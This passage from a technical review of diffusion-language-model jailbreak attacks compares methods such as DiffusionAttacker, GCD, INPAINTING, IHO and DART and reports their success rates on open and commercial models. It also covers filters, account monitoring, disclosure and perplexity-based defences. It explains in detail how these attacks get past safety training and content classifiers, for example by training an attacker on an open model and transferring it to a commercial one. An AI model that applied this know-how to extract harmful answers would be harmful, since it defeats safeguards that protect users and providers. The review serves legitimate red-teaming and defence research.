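Both terms are gradients with respect to $z_t$, and the condition $c$ is that the prompt meets the attacker's requirements. The diffusion model supplies the first term, which moves the vectors towards a plausible paraphrase. The second term moves them towards a lower value of $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$. The vectors carry little meaning in the earliest denoising steps, so the attack skips the second term there and applies it at regular intervals afterwards.

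The denoiser keeps prompts fluent, as COLD-Attack's hand-weighted fluency term does, but it makes the attack harder to reuse on other targets. Each row from Gumbel-softmax has one entry per token in the vocabulary, so DiffuSeq must share the target's vocabulary. It has to be pretrained again to attack a model with a different one.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 900 harmful instructions from AdvBench and HarmBench. They measured success by string matching and by using GPT-4o to check whether the answer was both harmful and consistent with the instruction.

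| Target | ASR, string matching | ASR, GPT-4o judge | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 74% | 0.451 |
| Vicuna 7B | 93% | 79% | 0.445 |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 77% | 0.427 |
| Alpaca 7B with safety training | 88% | 71% | 0.436 |

None of the five other attacks in the study reached success rates this high under GPT-4o. The prompts were also the most varied by Self-BLEU, although COLD-Attack's score was within about 0.01 on Llama 3 and Mistral.

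Three ablations each replace one part of the method. The table gives the ASR according to GPT-4o.

| Version | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Mistral | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 74% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| Usual target opening instead of the classifier | 64% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Token swaps instead of Gumbel-softmax | 70% | 70% | 72% | 60% |
| Random starting vectors instead of the diffusion model | 60% | 60% | 60% | 54% |

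Removing the diffusion model lowers the ASR by 14 to 19 points and makes the prompts much less fluent. Replacing the classifier lowers the ASR by 8 to 13 points. Token swaps lower it by 4 to 11 points and take roughly three to five times as long. But the version without a diffusion model still succeeds on more than half of the instructions, so gradients from the target seem to account for much of the attack's success.

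None of these ablations removes the guidance, which would be the most informative test, so they don't measure how much the guidance adds. DiffuSeq's unguided paraphrases might also do fairly well with enough tries, since plain paraphrases had some success even against the hardened versions of Llama 3.

A later conference version of *DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports higher attack success rates than the earlier version. As judged by GPT-4o, the rate rose from 74% to 87% on Llama 3 and from 79% to 91% on Vicuna, while the other attacks' scores on these models did not change. The new version describes a faster sampler, which should have produced different prompts, and the Self-BLEU scores do differ slightly. Yet the prompts' average perplexity and its standard deviation are identical to two decimal places, so some figures were probably left over from the earlier version.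 The lower success rates are safer to rely on, though they too come from a single group.

### Greedy Coordinate Diffusion: ranking drafts by token probabilities

Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), an attack by Turbal and colleagues, needs grey-box access, specifically the probability the target assigns to a continuation the attacker chooses. Like GCG, GCD repeatedly proposes token swaps, scores them and keeps the best, but it uses a diffusion model to propose the tokens.

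The diffusion model is the instruction-tuned version of Dream. INPAINTING works badly with such models, but GCD describes the task in Dream's instructions and has Dream write the adversarial prompt as part of its response, as instruction tuning trained it to do. Turbal and colleagues prefill some of that response so that Dream does not refuse.

The prompt starts as a row of masks. Each step then goes as follows:

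1. Choose some positions in the prompt at random.
2. Mask each of these positions in turn and take the diffusion model's most probable tokens for it.
3. Form a batch of candidates, each with one of these tokens in place.
4. Let the diffusion model fill all of each candidate's remaining masks in a single denoising step.
5. Compute the loss of each completed draft on the target.
6. Keep the new token from the best draft, and discard the words that the fourth step filled in.

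A chosen position may already contain a word, so GCD can revise earlier choices, unlike ordinary masked diffusion.

The fourth step is necessary because the target is autoregressive and was never trained to interpret masks. Suppose the attacker wants the station's information desk to answer "At nine", and the prompt so far is *When □ □ □ □*. The diffusion model proposes three words for the fourth position, with probabilities taken from the earlier table of 100 exchanges.

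| Candidate | Completed draft | Probability of "At nine" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When □ □ train □ | When does our train leave | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| When □ □ café □ | When does the café close | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| When □ □ museum □ | When does the museum open | 0.2 | 1.61 |

GCD keeps *café* and continues from *When □ □ café □*. Without the completion, the target would receive only *When café*, and its response to that fragment would be a poor guide to the finished question. Conditional sampling would usually produce the train question instead.

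The two models can have different vocabularies because the attack passes text between them rather than vectors. Dream can therefore write prompts for any target without further training.

The loss combines up to three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}.$$

The target term is GCG's loss on a compliant opening. The optional guard term is low when a separate filter model classifies the prompt as safe, and the fluency term is low when the prompt has low self-perplexity. GCD rescales each term to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, which stops the term with the largest numbers from dominating. But rescaling exaggerates small differences. Three drafts with losses of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 get the same rescaled values as drafts with losses of 2, 3 and 4.

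Once a prompt makes the target begin its answer with exactly the chosen opening, GCD keeps searching for one that produces a more harmful answer. The target writes a full answer to each prompt that produces the opening, and a small language model grades the answer from 1 to 5. If the target starts as intended but then evades the request, an extra loss term discourages the first word of the evasion. The attack collects at least eight prompts, and another language model picks one for the final test. The reported ASR is therefore the success rate of one prompt per request, but GCD selects that prompt after collecting many of the target's answers, which makes success much easier than with a single attempt.

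### How well GCD works

Turbal and colleagues used 48 requests from JailbreakBench for their main comparison and later ran GCD on 98. They compressed all four targets to four bits per weight to save memory.

| Target | ASR, 48 requests | StrongREJECT score, 48 requests | ASR, 98 requests | StrongREJECT score, 98 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 0.72 | 88% | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 0.78 | 94% | 0.80 |
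| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0.82 | 98% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 0.66 | 83% | 0.71 |

The ASR comes from the HarmBench classifier. Mistral's 100% is less impressive than it seems, because the model complied with about half of the requests when asked directly. The results on both Llama models are more impressive, since these complied with only about 4% of direct requests.

GCD's ASR on Llama 3 70B was 12 points higher in the larger test (81 of 98 requests) than in the smaller one (34 of 48), although Turbal and colleagues describe the two sets of results as highly consistent. If the larger test includes the smaller one with the same outcomes, GCD succeeded on 47 of the other 50 requests (94%). Either the 48 requests were unusually difficult for this target or the attack's results vary considerably between runs.

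None of GCD's targets had extra training against jailbreaks. Succeeding with one final prompt, as GCD did, is a stronger result than Best-of-N's success with at least one of 2,000 prompts. But Best-of-N failed almost completely against LAT and MixAT, and we don't know how GCD would do against them. Turbal and colleagues did not test whether GCD's prompts transfer to other models.

Two ablations on Llama 3 8B, both with the 48 requests, test what the search depends on. One deletes the masks before the target scores a candidate, instead of filling them in with the one-step completion. The other keeps a random token at each step instead of the best one.

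| Version | Exact opening | ASR | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | 100% | 85% | 0.72 |
| Without completion | 42% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Random choice | 0% | – | – |

The first two rows also show that the chosen opening is a useful target for the search but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak. Full GCD got the opening for all 48 requests, but the HarmBench classifier accepted only 41 of the answers. Without the completion, GCD got the exact opening for only 20 requests but succeeded on 31, so at least 11 successful answers began in some other way.

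In the third row, where the choices are random, the search's lowest loss averaged 2.276, compared with 0.073 for GCD and 0.288 for GCG. The diffusion model evidently does not produce prompts that force an exact opening without the target's feedback on word choice. But Turbal and colleagues report only the loss and exact matches for this version, not its ASR. INPAINTING gets harmful answers without any feedback, so a version of GCD with no exact matches could still succeed fairly often.

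The choice of the final prompt from the pool matters less. Across five selection methods, the ASR on Llama 3 8B ranged from 83% to 92%. Picking at random among the prompts with the best grades did as well as letting Gemini 2.5 Flash choose, at 85%. All five methods start from prompts whose answers a language model has already graded, so this test doesn't show how much the grading contributes.

### Why guidance did not help INPAINTING

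Lüdke and colleagues tried to steer INPAINTING with the same kind of information. In their guided version, the probability of each denoising step is multiplied by a score:

$$\tilde{p}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t) \;\propto\; p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t)\,\cdot\,\mathrm{Score}(x_{t-1}, y^*).$$

Likelihood guidance scores each prompt by the probability $P_f(y^* \mid x)$ that the target gives the fixed response. At each step, the diffusion model drafts several prompts, the target scores them, and denoising continues from the highest-scoring one. In tests, this did not improve on drawing the same number of additional unguided samples.

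Turbal and colleagues criticised INPAINTING's guidance for not dealing with masks, which a target can't read. But in the revised version of Lüdke and colleagues' paper, the algorithm scores complete drafts, much as GCD does, so something else probably explains the different results.

The guided runs scored eight drafts at each of 100 denoising steps, so each guided prompt required 800 evaluations by the target. The same number of evaluations could test 800 unguided prompts, and the chance that at least one of those works is $1-(1-\alpha)^{800}$ by the earlier formula.

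| Chance $\alpha$ that one unguided prompt works | Chance with 800 unguided prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 8% |

Suppose guidance raises the chance that a prompt works to 20%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this is a twentyfold improvement per prompt, but it wastes computation because 800 unguided prompts, which take about as much computation as one guided prompt, would almost certainly include a success. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the guided prompt is much more likely to succeed than the 800 unguided ones. (This assumes that an evaluation takes the same amount of computation as an unguided attempt, although the attempt also involves writing and judging an answer.) Lüdke and colleagues note that guidance failed to help in a setting where INPAINTING already had high success without it. Their attack broke the three ordinary models on every request, so guidance could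 only have made it faster on those models.

GCD's task is also harder. Lüdke and colleagues accept any answer with a StrongREJECT score above 0.5, while the first phase of GCD requires one exact opening. The ablation with random choices suggests that the diffusion model's own prompts almost never elicit it. When $\alpha$ is that small, a search that improves on its earlier attempts can easily beat repeated sampling, even if each attempt takes far more compute.

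GCD's feedback may also be more precise. Its completion step always fills the blanks with the most probable tokens, so two candidates differ only in the token under test and any changes it causes in the completion. The drafts in guided INPAINTING are separate random predictions that can differ in many places. Denoising then keeps only some words of the best draft and masks the rest again. In the information desk example, *When does the café close* might be chosen because of *café*, but the model might keep only *When does the* and then complete it as a question about the museum.

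So guidance can be essential for GCD's exact openings even if it doesn't help INPAINTING on easy requests. It is still unclear whether GCD gets more harmful answers than unguided sampling would if it had as many tries as GCD makes evaluations. One could test this by letting GCD's diffusion model write that many prompts without feedback and judging the answers from both methods with the HarmBench classifier.

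IHO needs the target's feedback only during training, whereas GCD and guided INPAINTING need it again for every new request.

### DART: small changes to a given prompt

An attacker with black-box access can't use the target to score an unfinished prompt. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, therefore train their attacker on the target's complete answers, as IHO does, but also limit how much the prompt can change. Their method, DART, starts from a given reference prompt and aims to make the target's answer as harmful as possible with only slight changes to that prompt.

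Requiring each changed prompt to stay close to a reference prompt turns the attack into a more specific audit. An unconstrained search looks for any prompt that causes a harmful answer, so it tends to find the model's weakest point and may return to it repeatedly. A developer then knows that the model can fail, but not on which subjects. With the constraint, the developer can choose references on several topics and compare the failure rates. If the references are ordinary harmless questions, the audit shows how near normal use is to a failure. A passenger might type a slightly altered version of a common question, but would never type one of GCG's suffixes.

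Nöther and colleagues write the task as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[R(P, M(T_\theta(P)))\bigr] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dist}(P, T_\theta(P)) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } P.$$

Here $P$ is a reference prompt, $T_\theta(P)$ the changed version, $M$ the target, $R$ the harmfulness of the answer and $\varepsilon$ the limit on changes. An autoregressive attacker has no natural way to control the distance between $P$ and $T_\theta(P)$, because it has to rewrite the whole prompt from the first word.

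DART represents the reference prompt as a single vector, its sentence embedding. A small network takes the prompt and its embedding as input and predicts a noise vector, which DART subtracts from the embedding. An existing method, vec2text, then converts the result into words. It generates a candidate text and repeatedly corrects it by comparing its embedding with the desired vector.

The network learns by reinforcement learning. It tries random variations of its noise vector, the target answers the resulting prompts, and a toxicity classifier grades the answers. Variations that lead to more toxic answers become more likely. A penalty of

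$$\max(0, \lVert \mu \rVert - \varepsilon)$$

discourages changes above the budget, where $\mu$ is the noise vector that the network predicts. With a budget of 0.5, a vector of length 0.4 costs nothing, and one of length 0.7 costs 0.2. The penalty applies to the vector and not to the final text, so vec2text can still move the prompt further away if its reconstruction is inaccurate.

DART uses less of diffusion than its name suggests. It adds a learned noise vector to the text's embedding in a single step, with no denoising. Its results are therefore stronger evidence for editing prompts in an embedding space than for using diffusion models.

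### What the constrained audit found

Nöther and colleagues took reference prompts from two collections, one of human attempts to provoke harmful answers and one of harmless instructions. The targets were an instruction-tuned GPT-2, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the answer a toxicity probability above 50%. People also checked 100 toxic answers per method to see whether they were still related to the reference prompt.

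With budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, DART drew more toxic answers than any other method with prompts close to the reference, and its changed prompts mostly kept their original intent. This held even for harmless references, which had drawn no toxic answers from GPT-2 and Vicuna when unchanged. With a budget of 2, DART drew many more toxic answers but kept the intent less often. On Llama 2, every method found few harmful prompts close to the references.

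The other methods had trouble either raising the toxicity or staying close to the reference prompts. An autoregressive paraphraser, also trained by reinforcement learning, stayed close to the references but hardly raised the toxicity. On GPT-2, its ASR with the provocative prompts was 1.88%, below the 2.27% for the unchanged prompts. A language model whose instructions included examples of successful changes was better at raising the toxicity, but its prompts were less similar to the references. On Vicuna, their cosine similarity to the references was 0.40, compared with 0.69 for the same approach without examples.

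Part of DART's lead over the paraphraser may come from a better training signal rather than from its architecture. The two networks are about the same size, but the paraphraser received a fixed reward of −10 whenever its prompt fell below the required similarity. DART's penalty grows with the size of the violation, so it shows whether a change has brought the prompt closer to the limit.

Nöther and colleagues then used DART with a budget of 0.5 to audit Vicuna by topic. The attack was most successful on controversial and adult topics, where Vicuna produced insults, slurs and sexual content. It had little success with self-harm, terrorism and organised crime, or privacy. It also failed on most prompts about violence and about illegal or dangerous instructions, but non-violent unethical behaviour was an exception.

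This ranking depends on the classifier. A toxicity classifier is good at recognising slurs and insults, but it could easily miss a polite, accurate answer that gives dangerous instructions or reveals private information. Vicuna may therefore be less safe than the audit suggests on the topics where it appeared robust. Repeating the audit with a judge such as the HarmBench classifier would show how much of the difference between topics comes from Vicuna rather than from the classifier.

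A low success rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that no harmful prompt exists near the reference or that DART failed to find one. Nöther and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the best achievable rate. The audit therefore cannot prove that a topic is safe, although it can prove that one is unsafe.

### Searching over the starting noise

Another black-box approach leaves the diffusion model unchanged and searches for good starting noise. If a continuous diffusion model makes no random choices after drawing its starting noise, the same noise always produces the same prompt, so an attacker can search over noise vectors and let the model convert them into language. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find prompts that make a target write extremely long answers, which wastes the operator's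 computing resources but is not a jailbreak.

Two earlier attacks searched over random vectors in the same way, but converted them into tokens with a fixed random matrix, which produced gibberish. Al-Lawati and colleagues changed only this conversion, replacing the matrix with a diffusion model. One of the attacks, ThinkTrap, draws a group of noise vectors, sends the resulting prompts to the target and moves the search towards the vectors whose prompts got the longest answers. It made about as much progress with the diffusion model as with the random matrix, and used 3% to 11% more computation.

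The other attack, RareTrap, estimates how often prompts from the generator cause an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. Such answers can be too rare to count directly, so RareTrap uses a series of rising thresholds and multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each one after passing the one before. If 10% of prompts lead to answers of over 2,000 tokens, 10% of those to over 8,000 and 30% of those to at least 20,000, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.003$. With the diffusion model, RareTrap found prompts that caused answers of at least 20,000 tokens for nine of ten targets.

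The estimates varied widely with the generator. With the random matrix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to write an excessively long answer, but with natural prompts from the diffusion model, the two models' estimated rates were within a factor of 1.6 of each other. Such a failure rate depends on both the target and the source of prompts, as does the $\alpha$ of an attack like INPAINTING.

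The same search would probably be harder to use for jailbreaks. When the search is for longer answers, going from 2,000 tokens to 3,000 counts as progress even if both are far below the threshold. Most failed jailbreaks end in refusals that a judge scores at or near zero, so changing the noise vector would often make no visible difference to the score.

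## Tests on commercial models

Users of most commercial language models send text to the provider's servers and get text back, so a test covers the model together with any hidden instructions and filters. A harmful answer proves that the whole system can fail, but a refusal doesn't show which part stopped the attack. The provider can also change any part without notice, so the test may be impossible to repeat.

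The interface also limits the choice of attack. DiffusionAttacker reads the target's activations, which no text interface provides. GCD needs the probability of an opening that the attacker chooses. Turbal and colleagues argue that this requirement is realistic because an interface may provide such probabilities or the attacker can estimate them on a substitute model. Using a substitute makes GCD a transfer attack, however, and they did not test how well its prompts transfer. INPAINTING and IHO need only text output.

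### Early tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used three open models, Llama 3, Vicuna and Alpaca, as stand-ins for commercial models whose internals they could not access. They added up the three models' attack losses, so the guidance favoured rewrites that all three would internally classify as harmless. Llama 3 has a different vocabulary from the other two, and the description of the method does not explain how one diffusion model could generate text for all three.

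They then gave the rewrites, in place of the original requests, to existing black-box attacks. These were PAIR; PAP, which tries to persuade the target as one would a person; and CipherChat, which encodes the request in a cipher. The table gives the ASR without and with the rewriting, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46% → 60% | 39% → 44% | 8% → 17% |
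| PAP | 39% → 50% | 42% → 49% | 4% → 9% |
| CipherChat | 45% → 57% | 24% → 26% | 12% → 21% |

All nine rates rose, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe the gains as smaller on the stronger models, which is true in percentage points, but the rates on Claude 3.5 roughly doubled.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to diffusion. If the rewriting makes a request milder, PAIR starts with an easier goal and will succeed more often for that reason alone. A useful control would have been to run the same three attacks on ordinary paraphrases of the requests. GPT-4o also judges its own answers in the middle column. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

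### GPT-5

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* includes a test on a newer model, the August 2025 version of GPT-5. For each attack, Lüdke and colleagues sent it 100 prompts for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, or 10,000 prompts in total. They set the model's thinking to the minimum and cut off each answer at 256 tokens, less than a page of text. They judged the answers as in their other tests, with a StrongREJECT threshold of 0.5.

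| Attack | Source of the prompts | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| INPAINTING | Diffusion model, without any target | 53% |
| Best-of-N | Random changes to the spelling of the request | 13% |
| GCG | Optimised on Llama 3 8B | 4% |
| PGD | Optimised on Llama 3 8B | 1% |

With INPAINTING, a small public model wrote prompts that got past the safety training of a much more capable one on about half of the requests. With 100 requests, chance could shift this rate by about ten points in either direction, so the lead over Best-of-N is real. GCG and PGD differ by only three requests, which could easily be chance.

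The low rates for GCG and PGD are a poor measure of how strong these methods are. Both need gradients, which GPT-5's interface does not provide, so the test only measures how well their prompts transfer from one small model. Zou and colleagues had much better results when they transferred GCG suffixes to the commercial models of 2023, but they had optimised those suffixes on several requests and models at once.

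Best-of-N is the only other attack in the table that works as intended, and it is weak against models that tolerate odd spelling. The comparison omits PAIR, which could have run directly on GPT-5 because it needs only text. On the hardened open models, PAIR came much closer to INPAINTING once both had the same number of tries. The GPT-5 test therefore shows that diffusion-written prompts transfer to a commercial model, but not that they transfer better than prompts from an ordinary language model.

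The number of tries matters here too. If every request were equally difficult, an ASR of 53% after 100 tries would mean that one prompt in 133 works, and 2,000 tries would succeed on practically every request. If instead GPT-5 were vulnerable on 53 requests and immune on the rest, further tries would add nothing. The real situation is probably between these two cases, and plotting ASR against the number of tries would help show where.

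Lüdke and colleagues ran GPT-5 at temperature 1, so some of the successes may also be hard to repeat, as they were for Best-of-N. An attack that works only occasionally still counts as a failure for the provider, though.

### GLM-5.3-Flash

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, another version of the IHO paper, describes a test on GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost reasoning model from 2026. Limbach and colleagues accessed the model through Z.ai's interface, which has a content classifier whose workings are not public. They noticed the classifier blocking requests during the experiments and counted every blocked request as an empty answer.

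Each attack had 128 tries per request and counted as successful if an answer scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT. The reported success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with the 40 requests that Limbach and colleagues had kept for testing.

| Attack | ASR on GLM-5.3-Flash | Requests broken, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 22.5% | 9 |
| INPAINTING | 27.5% | 11 |
| IHO, trained on GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.0% | 34 |
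| IHO, trained on Qwen-2.5-32B | 92.5% | 37 |

Without extra training, the diffusion model did about as well as Jailbreak-R1, an autoregressive attacker. IHO's training more than tripled the diffusion model's success rate, but it also works on autoregressive attackers, so the gain is not evidence of an advantage specific to diffusion.

The most worrying result for providers is in the last row, where an attacker trained only on Qwen, an open model without a filter, got past both GLM's safety training and a classifier it had never encountered. Limbach and colleagues suggest that it did slightly better than the attacker trained on GLM because Qwen is less robust and gave more harmful answers early on, which made the training signal clearer. The difference is only three requests, so it may be due to chance.

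Training on an open model also lets an attacker generate the roughly 92,000 training answers on their own computers, so the provider sees only the final prompts. These totaled 5,120 for all 40 requests in this test.

IHO trains on StrongREJECT's scores, so some of its apparent successes could be the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues' correction for false positives lowered the estimated success rates here too, but IHO's rate on GLM stayed high and clearly above INPAINTING's. One of the paper's authors assigned all the labels without knowing which attack or model had produced each answer. This check is limited, but it is more than was done for the GPT-5 result.

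INPAINTING's success rates of 53% on GPT-5 and 27.5% on GLM do not establish which model is safer, because the two tests used different thresholds, diffusion models and numbers of tries. The difference in threshold alone can account for a gap of this size. On the ordinary Llama 3 8B, INPAINTING succeeded on 95% of the same 40 test requests at a threshold of 0.5 and 50% at 0.8.

### What the tests leave out

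GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking and GLM with low thinking. More reasoning might help a model recognise a prompt's real purpose, or it might help the model work out a more useful answer to a prompt that has already got past its safety training. Neither team varied the setting, so their results don't show which effect is stronger. The effect of GPT-5's 256-token answer limit is also unknown, because a longer answer could have become more harmful or ended in a refusal.

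**Account monitoring.** Limbach and colleagues planned to attack models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing. They decided against attacking Anthropic's models for similar reasons and chose GLM instead. The suspension shows that OpenAI can detect and stop such an attack, but not how quickly or reliably.

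The earlier GPT-5 test ran under OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which supplied $2,000 in credits. It therefore measures how the model responds when the provider lets the attack run to the end. An ordinary customer might be cut off sooner. The published evidence is also biased against providers that allow such tests, because it includes attack success rates for them but not for providers that close the account early.

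Many companies use separate classifiers to check prompts and answers. The GLM test included such a filter, but outsiders can't switch it off to measure its effect. A test by Limbach and colleagues on an open model gives some idea of that effect. Adding the detector PolyGuard to Qwen-2.5-7B reduced INPAINTING's ASR on the test requests from 68% to 30% and IHO's from 97% to 65%, at the 0.8 threshold and with 512 tries. A commercial classifier could be better or worse than PolyGuard.

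Monitoring and filtering both work against an attack that relies on many tries. Take the simple case from above, in which one prompt in 133 works on every request:

| Defence | Tries per request | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 53% |
| Filter that stops nine in ten working prompts | 100 | 7% |
| Account closed after ten tries | 10 | 7% |
| The same filter | 1,000 | 53% |

The filter alone only makes the attack take ten times longer. It becomes much more useful if the provider also notices the failed attempts, because an attacker with these odds fails 132 times for every success. IHO weakens this protection because a larger share of its prompts work.

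Rate limits would do little to stop an attack of 100 tries, which takes less than two minutes at 60 requests a minute. Training IHO directly on a commercial model would take about a day at the same rate, but an attacker can avoid that by training on an open model.

**Later models.** The GPT-5 version in the test is more than a year old, and the newest Anthropic model in these three studies is Claude 3.5. Al-Lawati and colleagues sent diffusion-written prompts to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but to provoke extremely long answers rather than harmful ones. The GLM result shows that the approach still works on at least one 2026 model, but we can't infer from it how often the approach would succeed against the strongest current systems.

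### Disclosure to providers

Before releasing their code, Lüdke and colleagues contacted the providers of publicly available AI assistants to help them fix the problem. They do not name the providers or say how any of them responded. They have kept the generated prompts private and redacted the examples in the paper.

The paper gives three reasons for publishing the method. The method is easy to implement once someone has the idea, so others would probably have discovered it anyway. Diffusion language models are still new, so developers can still consider this kind of misuse before releasing more of them. Developers can also use the prompts to train more robust models.

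Advance notice helps providers less with this attack than with an ordinary software flaw. They can block known prompts, but INPAINTING generates new ones on every request, using a diffusion model that is already public. A lasting fix would have to change how the target model responds to a range of natural-sounding prompts, which takes longer than patching software.

Limbach and colleagues plan a more open release, with no access restrictions on their code or trained attackers. Their ethics statement does not mention contacting providers. They argue that their attacks add little risk beyond existing jailbreaks and that reproducible attacks make safety research more reliable. They will not publish the prompts and answers as a dataset, because anyone could use those without skill or computing power. However, the paper prints an unredacted example for each of several models.

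Whether to release the trained attackers is a harder question than whether to release the code, because a finished attacker lets someone generate prompts immediately, without first collecting thousands of scored answers and training a model. The GLM test suggests that these prompts can work on a commercial system the attacker was not trained against. Releasing the attackers only to researchers and providers would keep much of the benefit for testing but make the results harder for others to reproduce.

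## Measurements of perplexity and fluency

INPAINTING generates new prompts on every run, so a filter can't rely on a list of known ones. It has to detect some property that attack prompts share and ordinary prompts lack. High perplexity distinguishes GCG's gibberish from ordinary prompts, but INPAINTING's prompts should have perplexity about as low as that of ordinary text if the theory behind the attack is right.

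### What perplexity measures

For a prompt $x$ of $L$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where the probabilities come from some language model. If the model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had to choose among four equally likely tokens every time. Lowering one of the four probabilities to 0.0001 raises the perplexity to about 28. In a longer prompt, the same odd token has much less effect. Among 19 tokens with a probability of 0.25, it raises the perplexity only from 4 to 5.9.

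Low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. Suppose a text of four tokens has a perplexity of 4. If the text is repeated and the model predicts each repeated token with a probability of 0.99, the perplexity of all eight tokens falls to about 2, even though the repetition made the text worse.

### Filters on whole prompts and on windows

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters based on self-perplexity, which is perplexity computed from the target model's own probabilities. One rejects a prompt if its overall perplexity is above a threshold. The other splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window's perplexity is above a threshold.

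Measuring perplexity over windows helps because the average over a long prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. For example, a suffix might have 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each, while every ordinary token has a probability of 0.25. If 20 ordinary tokens come before the suffix, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 200. With 180 ordinary tokens, the prompt's perplexity is only 8.7, but windows inside the suffix still have a perplexity of 10,000.

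Jain and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench. The filters therefore let through all of AdvBench's plainly worded harmful requests and flag only text with higher perplexity. For each of five open models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and none passed the window filter.

A later experiment added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. With a moderate penalty, nearly all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the window filter, and the attack worked no better than sending the request unchanged. GCG could not lower the attack loss and the perplexity together. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the ASR from 32% to 52% and helped more prompts pass the window filter, so the first result was partly due to a poor choice of suffix length.

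The filters also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions when scoring whole prompts and 9% when scoring windows. The whole-prompt figure ranged from 3% with Falcon as the scoring model to 11% with Vicuna. Jain and colleagues consider refusing that many harmless requests untenable, and suggest using the filter to select prompts for further checks instead.

### Why the scoring model matters

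The same text can have very different perplexities under different models. Turbal and colleagues measured the perplexity of 5,000 ordinary chat requests under four models. The value that 10% of the requests exceeded was 245 for Mistral 7B and 536 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so a prompt that scored 300 on both would be unusual for Mistral but not for Qwen.

Part of the difference in perplexity between two models can come from how they split text into tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token with a probability of 1/16, the word has a perplexity of 16. If another model splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the word is just as probable, but its perplexity is 4.

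Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, therefore proposed one scoring model for all targets. It only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, or bigrams, in a trillion tokens of text:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs. If *train* occurs 1,000 times and *leaves* follows it 50 times, the probability of *leaves* after *train* is 0.05. The model adds one to the count of every pair so that no new pair has a probability of zero.

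The filter measures perplexity over windows of eight tokens, with a threshold of 38,276 chosen to let 99.9% of ordinary text through. The threshold is high because the filter predicts each token from only the one before it, which is a poor guide, so the number can't be compared with perplexity thresholds for language models. The filter needs only a table of token-pair counts, and anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt suspicious.

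The filter is also too simple to detect some nonsense, such as *The train leaves the bus leaves the train*, which contains only common word pairs. Its counts come from mostly English text. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions and 69% of the Finnish ones. A provider that used it on all its traffic would reject many people's requests because they weren't written in English.

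The filter almost completely stopped both ordinary GCG and PRS, an attack that improves a suffix by random search within a handwritten template. But when Boreiko and colleagues restricted both attacks to text that passes the filter, the attacks' average ASR over ten models fell only slightly, from 89% to 82% for PRS and from 28% to 24% for GCG. PAIR, which already writes fluent prompts, stayed at 13%.

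This result looks much worse for filters than those of Jain and colleagues, but the threshold was far more lenient. With a threshold that passes only 95% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on Llama-2-7B.

Boreiko and colleagues also compared their filter with a self-perplexity filter, using 50 requests and Llama-2-7B as the target. Both filters reduced the ASR of PRS from 90% to 62%, but getting past the self-perplexity filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. A filter that takes more computation to get past can therefore look safer than it is if researchers stop the attack early.

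### INPAINTING and DiffusionAttacker

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* compares the perplexity of INPAINTING's prompts under the target model with that of ordinary chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset, human-written prompts from the Dolly dataset, and the original requests in JailbreakBench. Lüdke and colleagues found similar perplexities for all four sets, as the theory predicts.

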